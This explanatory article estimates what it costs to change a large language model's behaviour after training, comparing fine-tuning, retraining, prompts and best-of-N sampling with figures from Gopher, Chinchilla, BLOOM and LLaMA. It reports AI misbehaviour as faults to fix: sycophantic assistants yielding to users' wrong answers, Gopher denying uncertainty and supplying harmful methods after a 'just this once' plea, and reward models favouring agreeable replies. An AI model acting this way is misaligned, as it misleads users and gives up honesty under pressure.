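# What it costs to change the behaviour of a very large language model after training

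## What it means to change a trained model, and four example families

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Developers build one in two stages. The first, which is long and expensive, gives the model a broad command of language and facts. The second, once a small addition but now a large undertaking, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers often discover faults only after both stages. For example, the assistant may invent references or give in whenever a user objects. The developer then has to decide how much of the work to redo. The options range from adding a few lines of written instructions to repeating the entire first stage.

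### From predicting text to answering questions

Models handle text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, illustrates this with the phrase "The study found that": a model might put 8 percent on "participants", 6 percent on "women", 5 percent on "men", and ever smaller shares on thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of a whole passage, as Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, set out:

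p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, xₙ the last, and the bar means "given".

The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's *parameters* or *weights*. Their count, N, is the model's size. In *pretraining*, the first and longest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast text collection. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. If "participants" comes next, a model that gave it 8 percent gets a penalty of about 2.5, and a model that gave it 50 percent gets about 0.7. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Collections this large are usable only because the next token in the text is the right answer,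 so nobody has to label anything.

A *base model* is a model after pretraining and before any further training. It can continue almost any text fluently, but a likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave their base model Gopher the question "What am I thinking?" and sampled three continuations. One was a story told by someone awake in bed at night, another read like a blog post about which films to see after the Golden Globes, and the third was a list of more questions. Each could plausibly follow the question on a web page.

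Making the model larger does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The model had the fact, but nothing in its training had favoured stopping once the question was answered.

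*Post-training* is all training after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. Its simplest form is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on examples of the desired output, such as an instruction followed by a good reply. It uses the same penalty as pretraining, but on different text. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight. A cheaper method is to train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

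*Reinforcement learning* uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer, or whole attempt at a task, is called a *rollout*. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the result can provide the score. Where quality is a matter of judgement, the score often comes from a *reward model*, which is trained to predict the score a human rater would give. *Continued pretraining* resumes next-token training of an existing model on new text. It is better suited to adding missing knowledge, such as a language or a technical field, than to correcting how a model responds.

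Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model, and the answer affects the cost. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 selected prompts and responses. The fine-tuned model could outperform an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings. The researchers proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that later training only selects the style and format in which the model uses them.

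In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned models that had random weights and no pretraining. After training on modern reasoning datasets, the models achieved substantial scores on competition mathematics and code. So a large enough post-training stage can teach a model skills without pretraining. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a thousand examples may be enough to change how a model replies, while teaching it a missing ability may take far more.

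### Four documented families

Companies seldom publish full details of how they train their leading models, so much of the public information on training costs comes from older ones. Four model families are especially well documented.

| Family | Developer | Year | Largest size (parameters) | Training tokens for that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
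| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open research collaboration | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion |
| LLaMA | Meta AI | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Rae and colleagues published Gopher's architecture, training settings and memory requirements, and also fine-tuned the model on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla to test how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training text. They used the same amount of computing as Gopher had needed, but on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and was much cheaper to fine-tune and run, which matters to anyone who has to alter a model later. DeepMind later built a dialogue assistant,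 Sparrow, on it.

BLOOM's developers documented their work the most openly. Le Scao and colleagues report that training took 384 chips, about three and a half months and 1,082,990 hours of computing, with one or two chips failing in an average week. Their text collection held around 341 billion tokens. During training, they added another 25 billion tokens of repeated text because of the Chinchilla results, bringing the total to 366 billion. They then fine-tuned the model on 13 billion tokens of written tasks in 46 languages, less than 4 percent of the number used in the first stage, and named the result BLOOMZ.

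LLaMA is valuable for the later work that started from it, including the 1,000-example experiment. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the model only on publicly available text, described the mixture source by source, and released the weights to researchers, who could then change its behaviour themselves.

These models date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones have long surpassed them, but they are still useful as worked examples because their figures are published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. BLOOMZ's 4 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a leading developer spends on post-training today.

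### Altering the model or training it again

Pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Hoffmann and colleagues say it is typically feasible to train such a model only once.

According to Kaddour and colleagues, OpenAI meant to remove from the training text of GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, any passages that overlapped with the tests it would later use to grade the model. After training, it found that a bug in its code had left some of the overlaps in. OpenAI could not afford to train the model again, so it kept the model as it was and added versions of the tests without the suspect questions.

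Rae and colleagues argue that developers should address many harms after pretraining, when corrections are faster. Facts and social expectations change faster than anyone can retrain a model. The right behaviour also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, while a translation system may have to reproduce it faithfully. Removing abusive text from the pretraining data can also make a model worse at recognising it.

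But they also concede that this is an empirical bet, which has to be tested separately for each fault. Some problems, such as leaks of private information and weak performance in neglected languages, can be treated well during pretraining. If a later correction fails, the mistake stays until the model is replaced. Corrections can also do damage. Kaddour and colleagues describe attempts to edit a single fact in a model's weights that disturbed unrelated associations. Altering a model is nearly always cheaper than retraining it, but the result may not be good enough.

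### What the developer pays for

A price that covers only the training run can leave out most of the expense of changing a model. The costs fall into six categories.

- Computing is the most visible. Its basic unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Invoices usually count *GPU-hours*, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator chip used for one hour. The largest LLaMA model occupied 2,048 chips for about 21 days, which comes to roughly a million GPU-hours, close to BLOOM's total.
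- Chip memory decides whether a job can run at all. Gopher's weights and the bookkeeping for training them filled 2.5 tebibytes, while each core of DeepMind's chips held 16 gibibytes, so at least 160 cores had to share the load before any work began. Full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 gigabytes, by a figure that Kaddour and colleagues cite. With an adapter, and with the original weights compressed to lower precision, the same model fits on one 48-gigabyte chip.
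- Data for post-training needs more human effort per token than web text does. People have to write examples or compare answers, or else check what another model has generated. Barolo puts the number of human-written demonstrations behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, at roughly 13,000; modern systems often train on millions of examples, many of them synthetic.
- Checking comes round more than once. Developers typically train, test and train again until the model meets its specification, and they have to test for new faults as well as for the old one.
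- Some methods add a cost to every answer. A written instruction needs no training, but the model has to process it with each request for as long as the product exists. Longer reasoning before each reply has the same drawback.
- Repetition is easy to forget. An adapter belongs to the weights it was trained with, so when the developer moves to a new model, that training has to happen again. The examples and the tests can usually be kept, which is a reason to spend more care on them than on any single run.

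### A worked case: the assistant that gives in

An invented example makes these costs easier to compare. Suppose a company runs an assistant with 70 billion parameters, the same size as Chinchilla and slightly larger than the biggest LLaMA. The company has the weights and can train them. The assistant has already been through post-training and does most of its work well, but it agrees with users' mistakes. When asked for 15 percent of 80, it correctly answers 12, but if the user replies that the answer is surely 15, it apologises and accepts 15. Any price given for this example is an estimate based on published figures.

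The company wants the assistant to keep to a correct answer under pressure and explain it politely, but it must still give way when the user is right. Everything else it does well should stay the same. These conditions rule out some simple fixes, such as training only on examples of standing firm, which could easily make the assistant stubborn.

The remedy also depends on where the fault came from. Barolo traces this kind of flattery partly to post-training, because training on human preferences rewards the model for being agreeable. Kaddour and colleagues summarise research that fits this. It found that models were more inclined to repeat a user's political views after reinforcement learning from human ratings. It also found that larger models repeated users' preferred answers more than smaller ones did, so the ratings may not be the whole cause. If they are the main cause, a new base model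 would not help the company much, because it could use a million GPU-hours on pretraining and then bring the fault back by training on the same ratings.

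## How to estimate the cost, and how it grows with model size

A training run takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The formula works for full fine-tuning as well as pretraining, because both run the same calculation on different text. A developer can therefore compare the compute needed for a small correction and a complete retraining before renting any chips.

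### Where the six comes from

A language model is a stack of layers, each made largely of tables of weights. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to make a prediction. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the layer adds the product to a running total. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight. It starts from the penalty at the output and moves back through the layers, doing two calculations at each, both about as large as the forward one. One calculation finds how the penalty would change if each weight changed. The other finds how it would change with the layer's inputs, which the software has to know before it can deal with the layer below. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, and the total for D tokens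 is

training FLOP ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

The adjustment itself happens only once per batch, and a batch in pretraining can hold millions of tokens, so it adds very little.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the 6ND rule by adding up the operations in each part of six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, still assuming that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Their totals ranged from 1 percent below 6ND to 10 percent above it. This error is small enough for a budget, since rental prices for chips can change by more than that in a week.

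The rule fails on very long texts because of attention, a step in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage. The computation this takes depends on the passage's length as well as on the model. For a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, the count by Hoffmann and colleagues implies that the comparisons add about 4 percent to the computation at 2,048 tokens, the passage length in Gopher's training, and would add roughly 200 percent at 100,000 tokens. Efficient software can halve this addition by skipping comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to use, as Touvron and colleagues did for LLaMA. A company that fine-tunes on short conversations can ignore the comparisons.

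### Gopher's figures and the extra third

DeepMind trained every model in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute differs almost entirely because of their size. Rae and colleagues reported the training FLOP for four of them.

| Parameters | Estimate (6ND) | Reported FLOP | Reported ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million | 7.51 × 10²⁰ | 7.51 × 10²⁰ | 1.00 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.52 × 10²¹ | 2.47 × 10²¹ | 0.98 |
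| 7.1 billion | 1.28 × 10²² | 1.28 × 10²² | 1.00 |
| 280 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 6.31 × 10²³ | 1.25 |

The 6ND estimate is almost exact for the three smaller models, but the largest took 25 percent more computation than 6ND, mainly because of limited memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and in a large model these don't fit in the chips' memory. The software can discard most of them and compute them again when the backward pass reaches their layer. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the computation per token by a third, from 6N to 8N.

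Recomputation, which Rae and colleagues call an "immense tax", took 17 percent of the chips' time on Gopher but does not appear in the breakdown for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. A complete second forward pass would have brought Gopher's training compute to 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Rae and colleagues reported. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, later recalculated the compute for the same run as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which differs from the reported figure by about 10 percent.

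Touvron and colleagues reduced the extra compute for LLaMA by saving the activations that take the most compute to produce and recomputing only the rest. The estimates below use plain 6ND, and recomputing every activation would add a third.

### Linear growth for fine-tuning, quadratic growth for retraining

On a fixed dataset, the computing required grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter version is 17 times the size of its 417-million-parameter version and took 17 times as much computing to train. Likewise, fine-tuning a 700-billion-parameter model should take ten times as much computing as fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the same examples.

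Pretraining usually grows faster, because developers give larger models more text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow together, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting 20N in place of D gives

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A model ten times larger then costs 100 times more to retrain, but only ten times more to fine-tune on the same data.

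The rule that training compute grows with the square of model size is less certain than the formula suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. Their projections imply that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes 102, 110 or 152 times as much compute, depending on the method. The highest figure comes from fitting an equation to the final losses of all their runs. In that fit, the best amount of text grows faster than the model.

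Developers also depart from the rule of twenty tokens per parameter on purpose. The rule gives the best model for a training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Touvron and colleagues trained the smallest LLaMA, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. They trained their two largest models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and GPU-hours grew almost linearly with size, with twice the parameters taking 1.93 times the GPU-hours. Quadratic growth comes from giving larger models more data. Repeating an existing run on the same text takes 6ND operations, with the original D.

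The four families divided their computing between size and text in different ways, and this affects the price of every later change.

| Model | Pretraining FLOP (6ND) | FLOP per fine-tuning token (6N) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.68 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.42 trillion |
| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.39 trillion |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.06 trillion |

Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA-65B are within 20 percent of each other in pretraining compute, but each fine-tuning token takes four times as much compute on Gopher as on Chinchilla. DeepMind's dialogue training for Gopher, on about 5 billion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.7 percent of its pretraining compute. The same text would have taken a quarter of that on Chinchilla. Pretraining compute is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to change a model. The parameter count, N, is a much better one, even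 if training only some of the weights reduces the compute needed.

### Memory and the number of chips

Memory sets the minimum number of chips, because the model and everything needed to train it must fit in the chips' combined memory at the same time, unless you use slow workarounds.

Most developers adjust the weights with an algorithm called Adam or a close variant of it. In its ordinary form, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

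- 2 bytes for the weight, in the 16-bit format that the chips use for most of the arithmetic;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the result of the backward pass that indicates which way to move the weight;
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, without which very small adjustments would disappear in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

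On this basis, Gopher would need 4.5 terabytes and Chinchilla 1.1 terabytes. With 80 gigabytes per chip, that is at least 56 chips for Gopher and 14 for Chinchilla, before counting activations. The company with the 70-billion-parameter assistant would need as much memory as Chinchilla. Since such chips usually come in servers of eight, it would probably rent 16. That leaves about 10 gigabytes per chip for activations, so some recomputation is likely. Running a finished model requires memory only for the 2-byte weights and some working space. Chinchilla's weights fit on two chips and Gopher's on seven.

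Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and developers have worked with less. Gopher's 2.5 tebibytes comes to just under 10 bytes per parameter, because Rae and colleagues kept no 32-bit copy and their figure excludes the gradients. They later found that omitting the copy had reduced quality somewhat, and DeepMind stored one for Chinchilla. For fine-tuning Gopher, they also replaced Adam with Adafactor, which stores less information per parameter. The often-quoted 780 gigabytes for fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model is 12 bytes per parameter, which matches the list above without the 32-bit copy.

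*Mixture-of-experts* models, a common design among recent large models, need one parameter count for estimating compute and another for memory. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The N in 6ND should therefore count only the weights used for a single token. But all the experts have to stay in memory, along with their gradients and running averages, because the routing changes from token to token and a large batch will use nearly all of them.

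A hypothetical model with 700 billion parameters, of which 70 billion are active for any one token, would need about as much computing per token as the company's assistant. But its training state would fill 11.2 terabytes, which would take at least 140 chips instead of 14. Estimating the cost of changing such a model therefore requires both parameter counts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite research in which the computing advantage of this design shrinks as models get very large. They add that the research may have underestimated the design because it held the number of training tokens fixed.

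### From FLOP to GPU-hours and money

Chips seldom run at their rated speed. They wait for data from memory and from one another, and they do work that 6ND leaves out. On Gopher, calculations with the weights took 51 percent of the chips' time and attention took 8 percent. Recomputation, communication between chips and other overheads took the rest. *Utilisation* is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use it to convert FLOP into money:

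GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The H100, an older Nvidia chip that companies still rent widely, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP an hour. Renting one cost $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

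Suppose the company collects 20,000 conversations in which the assistant handles disagreement well. At 500 tokens each, they total 10 million tokens. One pass of full fine-tuning on them takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 3 GPU-hours, or $9. On 16 chips, the computation would take 11 minutes, and loading the model could well add several more. Retraining from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 410,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million. The next table repeats the calculation for models a tenth and ten times the size.

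| Parameters | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | Retraining at 20 tokens per parameter | Retraining ÷ fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.3 GPU-hours, $0.90 | 4,100 GPU-hours, $12,000 | 14,000 |
| 70 billion | 3 GPU-hours, $9 | 410,000 GPU-hours, $1.2 million | 140,000 |
| 700 billion | 30 GPU-hours, $90 | 41 million GPU-hours, $120 million | 1.4 million |

The ratio in the last column, pretraining tokens divided by fine-tuning tokens, grows with model size. So the more text a model was pretrained on, the stronger the financial case for fine-tuning it instead of training a new one.

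Dollar estimates are less certain than GPU-hour estimates. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53, compared with $2.74 for transactions, so the choice of measure alone could change an estimate by more than a quarter. Prices also don't reliably fall as chips age. In the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average H100 rate fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $2.80 two years later. Rates on longer contracts then rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and chips for immediate rental had sold out by February.

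Utilisation is just as uncertain. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, retraining the 70-billion-parameter assistant would cost $0.7 million to $3.3 million, while the fine-tuning run would still cost less than $25.

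### BLOOM and LLaMA as a check

BLOOM and LLaMA can be used to test the whole calculation because their developers published GPU-hours. Both were trained on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to weight benchmark questions, estimated training prices by assuming a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 40 percent utilisation and $1.50 an hour.

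| Model | Estimated GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours | Utilisation implied by the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 870,000 | 1,083,000 | 32 percent |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,230,000 | 1,022,000 | 48 percent |

An estimate of chip time that assumes the standard 40 percent utilisation is 20 percent too low for BLOOM and 20 percent too high for LLaMA-65B. BLOOM took more chip time than LLaMA-65B even though it needed about 30 percent less arithmetic, so ranking the two runs by FLOP would have put their costs in the wrong order. A developer that has measured utilisation on its own system should use that figure instead of 40 percent.

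At $1.50 an hour, BLOOM's GPU-hours would cost about $1.6 million and LLaMA-65B's about $1.5 million. The BLOOM figure is only an equivalent cost, because the model was trained on a publicly funded French supercomputer. An A100 costs less per hour than an H100 but does less than a third as much work in that time, so retraining the company's assistant on A100s would cost about $2 million instead of $1.2 million.

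Rental prices overstate the cost for companies that own their chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated the cost of large training runs from rental prices, and again from electricity plus the purchase price of the hardware spread over its useful life. The rental method gave results about twice as high on average. But owners have to pay for the chips up front. The paper estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, on equipment that cost $800 million to buy.

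### Why the final run understates the bill

These figures each cover only a single successful run. Before that run, developers run smaller experiments, abandon some attempts and test the results. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run, based mainly on GPT-3, BLOOM and two sources of evidence from Meta. LLaMA falls towards the top of that range. Touvron and colleagues put the whole project's electricity use at 2,638 megawatt-hours, 3.4 times the 777 megawatt-hours for the four final runs.

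The gap is wider across a whole company. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs, including post-training, behind their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

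| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain, partly because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run cost. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be around 12 percent, but that is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's spending covers only the computing it bought from others. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent less than a quarter of their research computing on final runs.

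This evidence doesn't justify multiplying the price of every planned change by ten, because company totals include research for future models and failed ideas, and a firm repeating a known recipe can skip much of that. For retraining the assistant, the range from Cottier and colleagues is a better guide, and it raises the cost from $1.2 million to between $1.5 million and $4.9 million.

Neither multiplier matters much for the small fine-tuning run, because fifty attempts at $9 each would cost less than $500. Staff pay is the larger expense. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four large models, including pay in company shares. They assume that a typical researcher or engineer costs about $330,000 a year. At that rate, a week of one engineer's time costs about $6,300, roughly 700 times as much as a single run.

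## Changing behaviour without a training run

The four ways to change a model's behaviour without a training run are to add instructions to the text it reads, choose among several of its answers, adjust its internal activity while it runs, and rewrite a few weights by direct calculation. Some of these take an afternoon to try. Even a failed attempt shows a developer what a training run would have to fix.

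### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The *prompt* is all the text that a model receives before it starts its answer. Developers put standing instructions at the beginning, usually in a *system prompt* that users don't see. Each prediction depends on all the text before it, so a description of a careful assistant makes a careful reply more likely.

An early test of this on a very large model used Gopher. Rae and colleagues put about 800 tokens in front of every conversation, starting with a short description of a polite, truthful assistant. The rest was a sample conversation in which the assistant answers factual questions, declines to give political opinions and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor.

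The prompt enabled Gopher to hold a conversation, whereas the base model had continued questions with stories and lists. It also affected toxicity. Larger versions of Gopher produced more toxic text when given toxic openings without the prompt, but when the prompt was included, toxicity tended to fall slightly as the models grew, except on the most toxic questions.

The prompt described an assistant that always tells the truth, but Gopher gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 (it is 0) and then denied having any uncertainty about its answers. It also offered to look things up, although it could not search. When a user asked how to make someone's life hell, it questioned the request, but it supplied two methods once the user said it was OK "just this once". That is close to the fault in the company's assistant.

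Rae and colleagues then compared the prompted model with the version they had fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred each about half the time, give or take four percentage points. Both models received the same 800-token prompt, so the comparison shows only that fine-tuning added nothing raters could detect once the prompt was there. The training text was also ordinary web dialogue, such as interview transcripts, and was not chosen to correct a particular fault.

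Researchers call the assistant's fault *sycophancy*, and they have tested whether prompts can reduce it in much newer models. Bhalla and Gligorić (*SWAY*, 2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a remark that favoured one answer or the other. They divided how often a model answers yes when the remark favours yes by how often it answers yes when the remark favours no, and took the base-10 logarithm as the score. A score of 0 means the remark has no effect, and 1 means a tenfold difference.

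A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models, made others worse, and had the least effect when the user sounded certain. A longer prompt worked better, using ten examples that made the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the sycophancy score on confident remarks fell from 1.40 (a 25-fold difference) to 0.02. But the same prompt pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against the user's view, further in that direction. The longer prompt also made the models write out several reasoning steps before each answer, which adds to the cost. Because the questions had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whether a model would defend a correct sum.

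The user's wording can work against the instruction. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations in eight wordings. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, is the same size as the company's assistant. Telling the model to judge independently tended to reduce sycophancy, while requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased it. A company that tests its instruction only on calm users will probably overestimate how well it works.

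OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It still began restoring the previous model's weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to training and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

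The original prompt may also have contributed to the sycophancy. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison reproduces an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and an OpenAI employee's remark that the launch prompt had unintended effects. A developer with a sycophantic assistant should read its existing prompt before adding to it.

### When a prompt costs more than fine-tuning

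A prompt adds to the cost of every answer, while the company pays for fine-tuning once. The point at which the two cost the same follows from the 6ND rule: training on a token takes 6N FLOP, and reading one takes only the forward pass, 2N. If the extra prompt has P tokens, the fine-tuning data has T tokens and the assistant gives A answers, the costs are equal when

2N × P × A = 6N × T

A = 3T ÷ P

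The model's size doesn't affect the comparison, because a larger model increases the computing needed for fine-tuning and prompting in the same proportion. With the company's 10 million training tokens and an extra prompt of 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning takes less total computing than prompting after 30,000 answers. With Gopher's 800-token prompt and 5 billion tokens of dialogue, it takes less after about 19 million answers.

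Real prompts are often longer than 1,000 tokens. *HERO* (2026), which compares programs that write and refine prompts automatically, reports final lengths of 1,400 to 2,500 tokens for its own method and 17,000 to 53,000 for a competing method. At 53,000 tokens, the break-even point falls below 600 answers. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing between two prompts. A cheaper search for a prompt saves money once, but if it produces a longer prompt, every later query costs more.

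The formula includes only computing, which is a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. At $2.95 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, reading 1,000 extra tokens per answer costs the company about $290 per million answers. If fine-tuning also takes a week of an engineer's time, at about $6,300, the break-even point rises from 30,000 answers to about 22 million. Collecting the examples would raise it further. In *ML-Agent* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks, preparation cost $322.81, two thirds of it for collecting demonstrations. The trained model typically recovered that cost within a few thousand task attempts, because each attempt was much cheaper than one by a larger prompted model.

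*Prompt caching* moves the break-even point further still. When many requests begin with the same text, the software can store the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. The model still has to compare each new token with the stored ones, but for a model with Chinchilla's dimensions and a typical short reply, this takes only about 1 percent of the arithmetic of reading the prompt again. If caching reduces the cost of the repeated text to a fraction c of the full cost, the formula becomes

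A = 3T ÷ (cP)

At c = 0.01, the company breaks even on computing alone at 3 million answers. The stored results take up about 2.6 gigabytes of chip memory per 1,000 tokens in a model of that design, although requests can share them. For a company that rents a model through an interface, c is the discounted price on its bill as a fraction of the normal price. If that fraction is one tenth, the break-even point is 300,000 answers.

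*TRACER* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a system that learns to discard text an AI agent no longer needs. Training cost $2,800, which the savings repaid in 24 days at $3 per million input tokens and in 42 days at about $1.70. Anything that makes input cheaper weakens the case for training in this way.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software picks tokens at random. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model produces N answers, a reward model or another scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. DeepMind's Sparrow selected answers this way. This section writes the number of answers as k to avoid confusion with the number of parameters.

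Best-of-N sampling needs no access to the model's weights. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a voice assistant it buys from another company. The manufacturer can't train the model, but it can sample answers and choose among them.

How strongly the method favours high scores depends on k. Suppose an answer would beat a share u of the model's possible answers. Selection then multiplies its probability by

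k × uᵏ⁻¹

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples makes the highest-scoring answers 16 times as likely and an answer in the middle of the range about 2,000 times less likely. Drawing more samples therefore makes the scorer's errors matter more. Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with three models and an open reward model. As they drew more samples, the chosen answer's score kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

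The danger is greatest when the scorer has the same fault as the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used questions where a user either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Drawing more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

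Sriraman and Block (2026) defend the method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that it is optimal for *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons that its answers win, when k is properly tuned and the model and scorer meet mild conditions. This result does little to help the company, because people who like agreement may vote for the sycophantic answer. Correcting the scorer is a better remedy. In an experiment described in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), researchers built a detector for sycophancy inside a reward model and used its signal to adjust the reward. Selecting answers by the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy in several open models.

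Even a perfect scorer can choose only from the answers the model produces. If the company's assistant holds its ground in 20 percent of samples, a set of 16 samples will include at least one good answer 97 percent of the time. If it does so in one sample in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 percent.

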